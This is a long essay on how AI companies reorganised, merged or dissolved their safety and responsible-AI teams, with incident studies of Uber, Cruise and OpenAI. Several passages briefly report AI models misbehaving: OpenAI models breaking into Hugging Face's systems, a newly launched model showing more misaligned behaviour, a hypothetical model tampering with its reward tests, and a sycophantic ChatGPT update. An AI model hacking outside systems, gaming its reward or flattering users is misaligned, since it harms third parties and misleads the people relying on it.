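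A safety team should be able to have both independence from developers and access to their models. British company law gives auditors a right to see a company's books, although they do not work for the company. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and commissioned assessments from outside evaluators, including Apollo Research. Testers can work apart from the developers if they are guaranteed the right version of the model and enough time to test it. The guarantee matters because outsiders depend on what Google chooses to share. A team with guaranteed access, reporting to someone responsible for neither sales nor lobbying, would answer most of the objections to both of Google's moves.

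### Microsoft

In March 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay less than a day after launch because users had got it to post racist messages. Over the next three years the company built up several AI ethics groups. Two of them had overlapping tasks but different powers. The Office of Responsible AI, created in 2019 and led by the lawyer Natasha Crampton, wrote rules for the whole company and reviewed sensitive uses of AI, such as facial recognition. The Ethics and Society team worked inside the engineering organisation, where its designers and researchers helped product teams apply those rules.

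In *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (2023), Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer described how the second team ended. It had about 30 people in 2020. In October 2022 a reorganisation moved most of them to other teams and left seven. John Montgomery, the executive in charge, told staff that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, but he declined, saying the team was not disappearing and more of its work would happen within product groups. Microsoft closed the remaining team in March 2023, as part of 10,000 layoffs.

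The team had to persuade product managers to act on its advice, as in the dispute over Bing Image Creator. The team warned that the tool, which used an OpenAI model, could take work from artists by imitating their styles, and suggested blocking prompts that named living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft began testing the tool with the public without adopting this suggestion. Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the team's concerns. These accounts could both be true, since Microsoft may have addressed the concerns in other ways.

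Microsoft said that the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI had grown over six years, so the closure does not show that the company was spending less on the subject. But it did lose a group that specialised in explaining the rules to engineers. Former members said that product teams often could not tell how the office's principles applied to their own work, and after 2023 those teams had less help working this out.

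Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI when it closed Ethics and Society, and its latest transparency report describes a much larger review operation than the one Ethics and Society had worked beside. A company can easily close one team while expanding another, and a headline about the closure leaves out the expansion.

### Twitter

In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces. The company gave the problem to its machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability team, which Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist, began leading in early 2021. Her team tested the cropping software and found small biases in favour of women and of white people. Twitter then stopped cropping most photos automatically and let users see how a picture would look before posting it.

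Twitter's team sat within engineering and had no general power to block a release, but it could publish unflattering results. One of its studies found that Twitter's ranking algorithm amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the left in six of seven countries, though the team could not fully explain why. The study's publication suggests that managers tolerated a good deal of independence, although Google had also published critical work by its Ethical AI team before its dispute with Gebru.

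Elon Musk bought Twitter at the end of October 2022. On 4 November he laid off about half of its staff, including Chowdhury and almost all of her team, as Will Knight reported in Wired's *Elon Musk Has Fired Twitter's ‘Ethical AI’ Team* (2022). No other team took over her team's research.

The later changes to Twitter's privacy reviews matter more for the drift hypothesis. An FTC order required Twitter to assess the privacy risks of new products before launching them. Within a week of the layoffs, its heads of privacy, security and compliance had resigned. The Verge published a message in which a company lawyer told colleagues that engineers would now have to "self-certify" that they were following the order. The lawyer thought this put the engineers at serious personal and legal risk. In a court filing the following year, the government cited testimony from the former privacy chief that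 departures had left nobody responsible for more than a third of Twitter's privacy controls.

The message supports the drift hypothesis, because legal risk seemed to be moving to the people who took over approval. The testimony supports the rival view that responsibility can end up with no one. Neither is a good basis for general conclusions, because few companies lose half their staff in a day. But the case shows that a legally required review can lose most of its reviewers within two weeks.

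Twitter, now called X, became part of Musk's AI company xAI in March 2025. xAI's rules for release decisions were among the weakest in SaferAI's comparison.

### Meta

Facebook (now Meta) began building a team to study the effects of its algorithms on society in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. It became the Responsible AI team. Karen Hao investigated the team for MIT Technology Review in 2021 and found that executives had steered it toward measuring bias and away from misinformation and polarisation, which were harder to reduce without also reducing the time people spent on the site. Facebook disputed her account. The team built a tool to help engineers test whether an algorithm treated groups fairly, but the news feed and advertising teams did not have to use it.

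A second group, Responsible Innovation, had about two dozen engineers and ethicists who looked for possible harms in new products. Meta disbanded it in September 2022 and said most of its members would do similar work elsewhere in the company. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had split up the Responsible AI team as well. Most members joined the generative AI product group, and others went to the AI infrastructure group. Meta said the former team members would continue to support responsible AI across the company.

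Pichai made the same argument for access at Google five months later. Engineers who build a chatbot are more likely to fix an unfair answer if the tester who found it works on their team. But the tester's priorities are then set by a manager in the product group. If the group needs her to spend three months making the chatbot faster, nobody outside it is likely to notice that the fairness tests have stopped. Such lapses are easier to detect when the company still has a named responsible AI team.

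Meta's compulsory reviews had stronger legal support, from the FTC's 2019 privacy order. Reviewers also considered risks to young people and the spread of harmful content. For years, product teams could not launch important features without their approval. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025), by Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond of NPR, describes internal documents that set out a plan to automate up to 90 percent of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team itself would then confirm that it had met them. A human would review the product only in some cases.

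Meta said the change would speed up decisions. It said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still examine "novel and complex issues", and that it audited its systems' decisions. NPR reported, however, that the documents discussed automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, who had run the Responsible Innovation team, warned that most product managers and engineers were not privacy experts and that self-assessments had sometimes turned into box-ticking.

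Part of Meta's argument is reasonable. A person approving her fortieth minor change of the day may be no more careful than software. People can also make serious mistakes, as Meta's staff did when they approved chatbot rules that the company later disowned. Automated reviews could also leave more time for difficult cases. But a questionnaire can only sort products by what the product team writes on it. If the makers of the chatbot that recommends painkiller doses describe it as a general assistant without mentioning medicine, the system may classify it as low risk, and no human reviewer would discover the mistake.

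In October 2025 Meta laid off more than 100 people from the organisation that carried out these reviews. Michel Protti, Meta's executive for product compliance and privacy, told staff that automation had made the organisation's results more reliable. Approval remained compulsory, but for routine products software now granted it, and the product team vouched for the answers.

### Where the work went

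| Destination | What went there | Could the team block a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and compliance | Google's Responsible Innovation team, 2022 | Partly, by sending cases to executives |
| Policy | About 90 people from Google DeepMind, 2026 | No known veto |
| Trust and safety | Some of Google's AI reviewers, by 2024 | Partly |
| Research and model development | Google's responsible AI teams, under Croak in 2021 and in DeepMind from 2024 | No |
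| Product | Microsoft's Ethics and Society work, 2022–23 | No |
| Product | Most of Meta's Responsible AI team, 2023 | No |
| Product | Much of Meta's routine risk review, from 2025 | Yes |
| Security | None of these teams | |
| None | Google's outside council, 2019, and Twitter's ethics team, 2022 | No |

Responsible AI work most often moved to product teams, and managers at Microsoft and Meta wanted it closer to the people building things. Google's 2022 move into compliance is the clearest example of the work going instead to the legal, privacy or compliance staff who approved launches. Power and budget explain the other moves better than sign-off authority does, because generative AI products were attracting most of the companies' money and attention in 2023.

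None of the teams were moved into a security department, although security was the most common answer in McKinsey's survey of who is responsible for AI governance. The respondents mostly came from companies that use AI rather than build leading models. These companies may worry mainly about staff pasting confidential data into an outside chatbot, a risk that security teams would naturally handle.

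### Whether a sign-off protected a team

Google's outside council, Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, Twitter's ethics team and Meta's two responsibility teams all ceased to exist as separate groups. Google's Ethical AI team lost both its leaders and became part of a larger centre. All six groups were advisory, and none could prevent a launch.

Four reviews had more authority. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI still operates. Google still reviews AI launches, though it has split up the team that started the practice. Meta still requires its risk review but has automated much of it and laid off many of the reviewers. Twitter's privacy review was legally binding when the people running it left. Requiring sign-off therefore seems to have protected the reviews better than the reviewers. A company that has promised a regulator an assessment before each launch cannot easily abolish the assessment,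 but it can change who performs it and how long they spend on it.

Factors other than sign-off authority may also explain why some teams and reviews survived. The FTC ordered Meta and Twitter to conduct their reviews, so legal liability may be why those continued. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI had a lawyer in charge and a company-wide role, which may have helped it last. Google's AI reviews are the most useful test of sign-off's effect, because the company started them voluntarily and they survived several changes of manager, but by 2023 Google was citing new laws as a reason to expand them. Companies may also make a review compulsory because they already intend to keep it, in which case the sign-off would reflect management's support rather than cause the team's survival.

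A larger problem is that these histories come mostly from news reports. Journalists write about a team when its leader is fired or its members lose their jobs. They have no reason to report that a company's fairness reviewers kept working as usual, and much of the coverage in March 2023 mentioned the Office of Responsible AI only to say that Microsoft had kept it. The comparison therefore leaves out advisory teams that survived at less famous companies and compulsory reviews that companies quietly dropped.

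Company-wide layoffs also make it harder to tell why these teams were closed. Twitter dismissed about half its employees, so losing nearly all of the ethics team was worse than average but not extraordinary for a small group. Microsoft's 10,000 layoffs affected less than 5 percent of its workforce, which makes the complete closure of Ethics and Society look more deliberate. But that team had only seven people left, and companies often close groups that small for reasons that have little to do with their work. A fairer test of whether sign-off authority helps such teams survive would list every large company that had a responsible AI team in 2020, record which teams' sign-off was required, and find out what each team was doing in 2026. It would also track other small teams at the same companies, such as accessibility or user research, to see how many lasted.

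## How safety teams at OpenAI and other frontier developers changed hands

Among frontier developers, OpenAI has the fullest public record of reorganising its safety teams. Since 2023 it has closed three groups that worked on the long-term dangers of AI, split a fourth group's work by subject, and put its remaining safety staff under research managers. Much of the work went to other research teams, but there is no sign that those teams gained the power to stop a release.

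| Team | Task | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, July 2023 to May 2024 | Controlling AI much smarter than people | About 25 staff moved to other research teams |
| AGI Readiness, until October 2024 | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for human-level AI | Economic research went to the chief economist, the rest to other teams |
| Mission Alignment, September 2024 to early 2026 | Promoting OpenAI's mission | Seven staff moved to other teams |
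| Preparedness, from 2023 | Measuring severe risks from new models | Separate leaders for each subject by August 2026; OpenAI says the team still exists |
| Safety Systems, from 2023 | Making released models safe | Under a vice president of research and safety from July 2026 |

### Superalignment and its missing chips

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI far more intelligent than people. The team planned to build an AI about as capable as a human safety researcher and run many copies of it on the problem. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

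Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six anonymous sources who said the team never received anything close to that share. The team had a much smaller regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, the team got about 1 or 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware.

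OpenAI's promise of computing power was vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the Superalignment team whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. The team therefore had no agreed figure to hold managers to. The announcement also dedicated the computing power to the problem of superintelligence, and said that many teams would contribute to solving it. OpenAI could have argued that other teams' work counted or that most of the chips were due later, but it did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

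The Superalignment team needed chips because its experiments involved training models. In December 2023 it published a study of whether a weaker model could control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the chip shortage blocked its more ambitious ideas. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team that its requests had failed. Superalignment had its own name, leaders and public mission, but it depended on research managers for chips, the resource it needed most.

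Kahn's sources said only Sutskever had enough influence to argue successfully for more. As a board member, he voted in November 2023 to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and he never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five sources said the shortages got worse after that, while another said they had existed from the start. Both accounts fit the power-and-budget explanation better than the drift hypothesis.

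Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns*). Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that the company needed rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They wanted to focus more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

The losses went beyond one team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) in August that the number of people working on the safety of human-level AI there had fallen from about 30 to 16. His figures are one person's estimate, and some of the work may have continued under other job titles. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record.

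### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. When he resigned in October 2024, after more than six years at the company, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial. One reason he gave for leaving was the limits on what he could publish.

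OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team. Fortune (2024) reported that the company gave the team's economic research to its chief economist but did not specify where everyone else would go. The broader question of whether the company is ready for its own technology is harder to reassign than a forecast of how AI will affect jobs, because it belongs to no single specialism and answering it means judging the work of several other departments.

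The month before, Altman had announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, a longtime safety researcher. Its purpose was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026) reports that OpenAI also described the work as keeping its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". In early 2026 the company moved the team's seven members elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist". He announced his departure that July.

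Mission Alignment could not replace Superalignment, although Gizmodo described it as an apparent successor. It had seven people promoting the company's mission, while Superalignment had about 25 researchers and was supposed to get a fifth of the company's computing power. Superalignment's researchers had already moved to other teams by the time Mission Alignment began. It is less clear who, if anyone, took over Mission Alignment's work when it closed.

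### How Preparedness was already spread out

Preparedness was closer to release decisions than any of these groups. It began as one of three teams that replaced OpenAI's trust and safety division in 2023, after the division's head stepped down. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), Safety Systems would work on deploying models safely, Superalignment on future systems, and Preparedness on assessing models.

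OpenAI's Preparedness team changed leaders often. In July 2024 OpenAI moved its first leader, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told the newsletter Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left in spring 2025 for what he described as an intern role in healthcare AI.

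An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that Preparedness work was by then distributed across several teams for capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. The company had put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal, the group's chair, effectively ran this work and judged which safeguards a model needed.

This is the closest OpenAI has come to drift, because part of a safety team's work moved to a group that releases had to pass through. But the group could only advise, and the tests stayed with technical teams. The move also confused some staff. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so separated that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

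In early 2026 OpenAI hired a new head of preparedness, who was still in the post in July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The company had decided that preparedness needed its own leader again, months before reports that it had closed the team.

### Safety moves under research in 2026

Altman had already handed safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, that spring. Security went to Brockman, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which relied on reporting by The Information. In July Chen combined safety and research more fully. He told staff in a memo, seen by Maxwell Zeff of Wired, that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety.

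Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, replaced him as interim head and reported to Glaese. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

Chen wrote in his memo that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that the merger would give safety staff an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The merger also put at least two managers, Glaese and Chen, between Jain and Altman, the chief executive, who has the final say on releases. If Jain thinks a model needs another month of testing and Glaese disagrees, Altman may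 hear only Glaese's view.

Several other people with safety or ethics roles left that summer. Agarwal left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. She was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. Commercial executives were also leaving as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. Its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy all left within about a month of one another. A source told Axios that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026), though the deputy had left for health reasons. Because so many commercial executives left too, the departures alone do not show that OpenAI was singling out safety.

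### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and assigned the team's subject areas to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI told The Next Web, which had repeated the story, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, who all reported to Jain, "our head of safety".

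As Constantin pointed out in The Next Web's update, the Financial Times and OpenAI agree that different people are responsible for different subjects. OpenAI did not claim that one team still handled every subject, and the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. They disagree about whether several specialists who report to the same executive still count as the Preparedness team. Nobody appears to have lost their job in the change.

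The team might still have its own head below Jain, a shared budget, and meetings where the specialists compare results before anyone else sees them. Knowing whether it does would resolve most of the uncertainty, but OpenAI's statement mentioned none of these things, nor the head of preparedness it had hired that year. OpenAI had already described the work as distributed in April 2025, so the Financial Times may have reported the end of a long process, or OpenAI may have brought the work together again in early 2026 and then redivided it.

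Constantin's original article concluded that no single team had the whole picture any more. This could matter when risks combine. Suppose a model is fairly good at both hacking and biology. The cybersecurity and biology leaders might each decide that it falls below their danger threshold. Yet someone could use both skills to get past the checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and then to use the DNA.

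By OpenAI's account, Jain is well placed to notice this, and the Safety Advisory Group should see the test results afterwards. So someone may still look at the whole, even though the work is divided by subject. But Jain also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety systems, and a reviewer who receives separate reports may not think to ask for a test that combines them.

### Dismissals, resignations and the people who talk

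In the autumn, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, whose open letter asked the company's oversight bodies for help. The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information. The three said that firing them would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

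By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. Robinson's view deserves attention because someone who compiles safety reports would normally see evidence from many teams. Both his criticism and OpenAI's reply would be stronger with examples, such as a test that managers had ignored or a release that the company had delayed.

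Earlier, in 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. In early 2026 it fired a safety executive who had opposed the release of erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the allegation "absolutely false". In all these cases the company gave a reason other than the person's views on safety, and outsiders have no good way to check it. The ethics workers interviewed by Ali and colleagues feared punishment for objecting, and these dismissals would look much the same to coworkers whether or not the stated reasons were true.

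Lawfare argued in 2024 that resignations by people who take AI risk seriously are a warning, because such people would give up one of the best places to reduce the risk only if the company had stopped supporting their work. Lawfare also considered whether they might be insincere, or whether OpenAI no longer needed them. But Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic, a rival where they could continue similar research. This suggests that they thought Anthropic was a better place for it, which is a weaker criticism than saying that OpenAI had abandoned safety altogether.

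Much of this history comes from former staff or leaked documents. Until 2024, former staff who criticised OpenAI risked losing their shares under its exit agreements, so some critics probably kept quiet. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that the company would change it. Dissatisfied staff have since been freer to speak, but people who think a reorganisation worked still have little reason to talk to reporters. Leaked memos are good evidence of who reports to whom but poorer evidence of why, since managers also write them to win over their staff.

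### Influence over models or a judge in its own cause

Chen's argument for merging safety with research resembles Pichai's for moving responsible AI staff into DeepMind. If a model in training starts tampering with the tests that determine its reward, a safety researcher who notices in the first week can suggest a different reward, but two weeks before launch she can do little more than add a filter or ask for a delay.

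OpenAI's spokesperson also said that good safety decisions require understanding what a model can do, and that good research decisions require understanding how they affect safety, according to 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting. In 2024, several safety experts told The Information that separating Superalignment from other researchers might have been a mistake because it could set the two groups against each other. Superalignment's trouble getting chips gives this some support, since a manager in charge of both research and safety can move chips between them without having to persuade a rival.

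She can also move them the other way. Glaese is responsible for both improving models and finding out whether they are dangerous, so a worrying test result may delay her own work. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article critical of the merger, stresses that Glaese reports to Chen, so safety concerns go up through research management. Chen may want to hear them, but he gave faster releases as a reason for the merger, and a cautious safety researcher may need to resist those.

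OpenAI could still have a separate safety review if enough members of the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee are independent of Chen and Glaese. In 2025 OpenAI did not publish the advisory group's membership, so outsiders could not tell whether this was the case.

There is little evidence about how these changes affected safety. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6, which it launched in the week of the merger, showed more worrying misaligned behaviour than earlier models. The new structure can hardly have caused this, because OpenAI had already trained the model. Safety testing had also come under pressure under the older structure. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, although the company said that its practices remained rigorous.

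OpenAI froze or slowed some research and strengthened its monitoring after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. OpenAI also required stronger safeguards for Astra in September. Both steps are easier when one executive controls research and safety. But a public break-in would pressure any company to act, and the announcement about Astra did not identify who insisted on the safeguards.

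A better comparison would use OpenAI's internal records from before and after July 2026. It could count how many days testers had with each model, how often their findings changed a training run, and how often managers released a model against their advice. If the merger works as Chen hopes, testers' findings should lead to more changes during training, and testers should have fewer serious objections at launch. Fewer objections alone would not show that the merger had worked, because testers might have stopped raising them.

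### Anthropic and xAI

Former OpenAI safety staff founded Anthropic, which has no public history of dissolved safety teams comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI put safety under research but left the final decision with the chief executive. Anthropic combined research and safety differently, by making Jared Kaplan, a leader of its research, its Responsible Scaling Officer. If he took the blame for a harmful model, we could not easily tell whether it was for signing off on the model or for helping to build it.

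Anthropic has also lost safety-minded staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). His criticism is a reason to doubt that having a named safety officer is enough to satisfy a company's researchers. But it does not show whether the officer ever overruled researchers, and Coxon's resignation over the whole race to build advanced AI may have little to do with how Anthropic divides its work.

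xAI is harder to compare because it has published so little about who does this work. SaferAI gave its framework low marks for naming risk owners and for rules on releases. That could mean that nobody owned the risks, or that engineers handled them without the company writing it down. A history like OpenAI's requires teams with names, leaders whose departures reporters notice, and promises that someone can later compare with what happened.

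### Divided work and central control

The best description of OpenAI's history is that research leaders controlled safety work. When Superalignment asked for chips, a research executive delivered the refusals. Superalignment's staff moved to other research teams, and Chen and then Glaese took charge of the remaining safety work. This favours the explanation based on power and budget, because research leaders control the chips and the staff who train models.

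The work was also divided further as control over it was centralized. Specialists in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement now have separate leaders, who all report to Jain and, through her, to Glaese. This arrangement could give Jain or Glaese a good view of the whole if they have time to look, but it would leave a gap if either of them treated the separate reports as a complete assessment.

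The evidence fits the drift hypothesis less well. Altman handed safety work to Chen but kept the final decision on releases, whereas under the hypothesis the work would move toward the person who signs off. The Safety Advisory Group did gain governance work in 2025, but not the testing. OpenAI's rules allow the chief executive to delegate release decisions. If Altman delegated them to Chen or Glaese, research would have both the work and the sign-off, and an outsider might mistake this for drift even though the sign-off had moved to where the work already was.

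## What incident investigations found about who was responsible

Outsiders can often learn who manages a safety team, but seldom what happened when a member raised a concern. Incident investigations sometimes show this, because investigators and reporters obtain messages, test results and testimony that companies normally keep private. Incidents at Uber, Cruise, OpenAI, Meta and xAI have left enough evidence to examine who could approve the product, who knew of the problem, who spoke to outsiders, who took the blame and who was responsible for safety afterwards. Cruise is the only one of the five where someone with clear approval authority publicly left his job, and his authority covered statements to the press rather than the car.

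### Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the collision for 20 months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a self-driving unit with more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no safety plan and no manager who worked only on safety. The unit had given a safety manager's duties to its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management. So the risk had an assigned owner, but that person had a limited mandate and another job.

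Several decisions had left the car dependent on its operator. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's. Uber's engineers had programmed their system to wait a second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm. In autumn 2017 the unit cut the operators in each car from two to one, which it described as an operational decision that let it run more test cars. Each change had a practical reason, but the unit had nobody whose main job was to assess their combined effect.

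Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing self-driving cars, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that state bodies had not collected safety information from them either. By then, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents, mostly minor, while driving themselves.

Some people in the unit knew that its testing was dangerous. Amir Efrati of The Information reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations, had emailed the head of the unit, its vice president of software and five other executives and lawyers five days before the crash. Miller warned that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", and that some backup drivers kept their jobs despite repeated mistakes. He also told them to "work on establishing a culture rooted in safety", according to Fortune (2018).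 There is no sign that the lawyers who received the email could stop the tests or that they took over the work, though five days may have been too short for that.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, the operator, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer told the judge that Uber should share the blame, while the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only". As in the case of Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, one employee was prosecuted over events in which many people had a part.

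Vasquez is a natural example of Elish's moral crumple zone, but that doesn't make her blameless. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television show, although her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It also found that people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures, and Vasquez had made the same trip 73 times without an accident. Cameras in the car recorded what she was doing, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, even though the unit had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the previous year and dismissed nine of them.

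After the crash, Uber created a separate safety department under a newly hired specialist. It moved operator training from the operations department to the new one and made the trainers independent of the people developing and testing the cars. Any employee could ask the safety department to suspend testing over a safety concern. This fits the expertise explanation better than the drift hypothesis, because the work went to safety specialists rather than to an existing approver. But Uber made these changes after an outside review had recommended many of them and while the NTSB was still investigating, so they show what a company does under scrutiny.

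### Cruise's video

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her forward about 20 feet. Cruise said the vehicle had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permit for driverless cars and accused it of failing to disclose the dragging.

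Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told regulators. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former employees and contractors. It gives an unusually detailed account of how Cruise decided what to say.

Early news stories blamed the taxi for the first collision and left out the human driver. Shortly after midnight, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, joined an online meeting about how to respond. An interviewee recalled him saying, there or at a meeting later that morning, that he wanted to approve any video or statement for the media and that "nothing would be shared or done" without his sign-off. Cruise's statement of 12:53 a.m. did not mention the dragging, because Vogt and the others who drafted it did not yet know about it.

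At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director posted news of the dragging in the company's incident chat channel. More than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise began briefing officials that day, including senior leaders, lawyers and government affairs staff who would take part in the briefings. They planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. Employees said they did discuss the dragging fully with San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments. Cruise kept giving reporters an incomplete account even after its staff had the full video.

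Vogt signed off on Cruise's public statements, but they were still incomplete because he and his colleagues were mainly trying to correct the story about who caused the crash. The head of government affairs wanted regulators to see a short clip first, to "establish clear fault of human driver". This resembles the redefinition of risk that the drift hypothesis predicts. The people managing Cruise's reputation cared most that another driver had hit the woman first, whereas an engineer would want to know why the taxi moved with her underneath it. Cruise had a written plan that assigned roles in a serious incident, but at least one interviewee said staff had abandoned it that night because it was "too manually intensive".

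Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2024), the firm wrote that Cruise's approach reflected a "basic misunderstanding of what regulatory authorities need to know". Vogt had resigned in November 2023, and in December Cruise had dismissed nine other executives, including its chief operating officer, its chief legal officer and its head of government affairs. Blame thus fell on the man who approved the public statements, as the drift hypothesis predicts, but also on people who advised him or spoke for the company.

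In February 2024 Cruise appointed its first chief safety officer, Steve Kenner. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, so there was little time to see whether the new role could change anything.

### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT is the closest of these cases to the chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose, because testers had doubts before the launch but could not block it. The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

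*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had tested several versions of a ChatGPT update on small groups of users. The users preferred a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Members of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt wrong and created a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

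OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) helps to explain why the testers were overruled. Some of the company's safety tests could block a launch, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, so the testers had only their impressions to set against favourable numbers from users. Thiokol's engineers were in a similar position in 1986, when they had to prove that a shuttle launch was unsafe. OpenAI later said going ahead was "the wrong call".

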